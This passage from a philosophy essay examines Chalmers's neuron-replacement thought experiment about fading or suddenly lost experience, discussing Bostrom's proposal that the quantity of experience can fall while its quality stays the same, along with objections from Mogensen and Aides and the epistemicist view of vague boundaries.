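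If brain activity produces experience through a further law, the discontinuity remains. The law would have to link one proportion of neural matter to a vivid experience and a proportion smaller by one molecule to none. The handwriting case makes this pattern more familiar, but it doesn't involve such a law. Marks count as a sentence because of how people read and write, and no basic law sets the amount of graphite required.

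### Less of the same experience

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) suggests a way for experience to decline without becoming any less vivid. He begins by arguing that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone might do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. So we can ask how much of an experience there is as well as what it is like.

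Bostrom then argues that the amount needn't be a whole number. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building one from unreliable parts. One part might be an AND-gate, which should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, but gives the correct output only 99 per cent of the time. If a run needed a thousand such operations, they would all go right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Bostrom considers those lucky runs, in which the computer does exactly what a reliable one would have done.

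Now suppose we make the parts gradually less reliable until their outputs are completely random. The computer at first runs the program and has the experience, but by the end it produces the right sequence of states only by chance and has no experience. Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny drop in reliability could take the computer from all of the experience to none. The experience can't disappear piece by piece either, because every part of it depends on equally unreliable components. He concludes that its quality stays the same while its quantity falls smoothly, so a system might have 0.85 of a stream of experience.

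In the replacement series, Joe would then see the same bright red as the original person, but there would be less of his experience. He would have nothing to notice and would make no mistake about what the uniforms look like. For the invented brain of a billion molecules, the simplest version would look like this:

| Molecules replaced | Quality of experience | Quantity of experience |
|---|---|---|
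| None | Vivid | 1 |
| Half | Vivid | 0.5 |
| All but one | Vivid | One billionth |
| All | None | 0 |

Mogensen objects that this doesn't answer Chalmers. If a fall in quantity always leaves the quality unchanged, then Robot has the same vivid experience as everyone else in the series and is therefore conscious. If the quality stays the same only until the final step, as in the table, then consciousness is lost suddenly in Chalmers's sense, and Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's rejection of sudden loss.

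Even so, the last molecule, like every other, removes only a billionth of the original quantity of experience. A gold bar stays pure as we shave it away atom by atom until it disappears. The quality of experience might be like purity, in which case it could end suddenly without a jump in quantity. Bostrom adds that his view is compatible with epistemicism, because every system could either have experience or lack it, while those that have it have different amounts. So an opponent who accepts both views can allow an exact critical molecule and hold that losing it removes only a tiny amount of experience.

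Bostrom gives no reason to think that the quantity of experience would fall in the replacement series. In his computer, it falls because the parts become less reliable, which changes how they would respond to different inputs. The chips in Chalmers's series are as reliable as the neurons they replace. Bostrom also assumes that a suitably programmed computer would be conscious, and anyone who agrees has little reason to think that Robot isn't. He claims only to have weakened one argument for organizational invariance, and says that the principle may be plausible on other grounds. A biological theorist could adapt his idea by proposing that quantity depends on the proportion of living tissue, but she would need her own reasons for believing this.

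It is also unclear what a billionth of a vivid headache would be. Bostrom's comparison with the number of people in pain is clear enough for whole people, but only the argument from unreliable computers supports extending it to fractions of a person.

### Who would be mistaken

Someone who accepts sudden loss with no prior decline in the quality or quantity of experience avoids the problem Chalmers raises about Joe. Every system before the critical step has the vivid experience it reports, while every system after it makes the same reports but has no experience. So no system is both conscious and badly mistaken about what it is experiencing.

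Aides uses this point against Chalmers. Chalmers's argument against fading relies on a contrast between Joe and a system in which "all is dark inside". He allows that such a system could perhaps be so misguided about its own experience, but finds this much less plausible for Joe. Aides concludes that this argument doesn't apply to sudden loss, so the thought experiment is unconvincing unless Chalmers can rule out sudden loss in some other way.

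The case of Joe therefore doesn't support the claim that experience couldn't end all at once, though Chalmers offers other reasons for that claim. His principle that conscious beings generally judge their own experience correctly even favours sudden loss over fading, because if the loss is sudden, the principle holds for every conscious system in the series.

However, the last conscious system seems to be right about her own experience only by luck. She correctly judges that she has a throbbing headache, but the next system, with one more molecule replaced, makes the same judgment and is wrong. Nothing in her thinking or behaviour depends on whether the headache is there. The same is true of the original person if we compare her with Robot, but Robot differs from her in every neuron, whereas the last conscious system differs by only one molecule from a system that is wrong.

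This is especially awkward for an epistemicist. She says that we can't know where "brain" stops applying, because we would have held the same belief in a very similar situation where it was false. By that standard, the last conscious system doesn't know that it has a headache, even while its head is throbbing. The epistemicist could answer that this system differs from the next one in a way that matters, because it has the pain as evidence and the next one has no evidence. But the pain has no effect on what either system believes, so she would have to explain how it could be the reason for the first one's belief.
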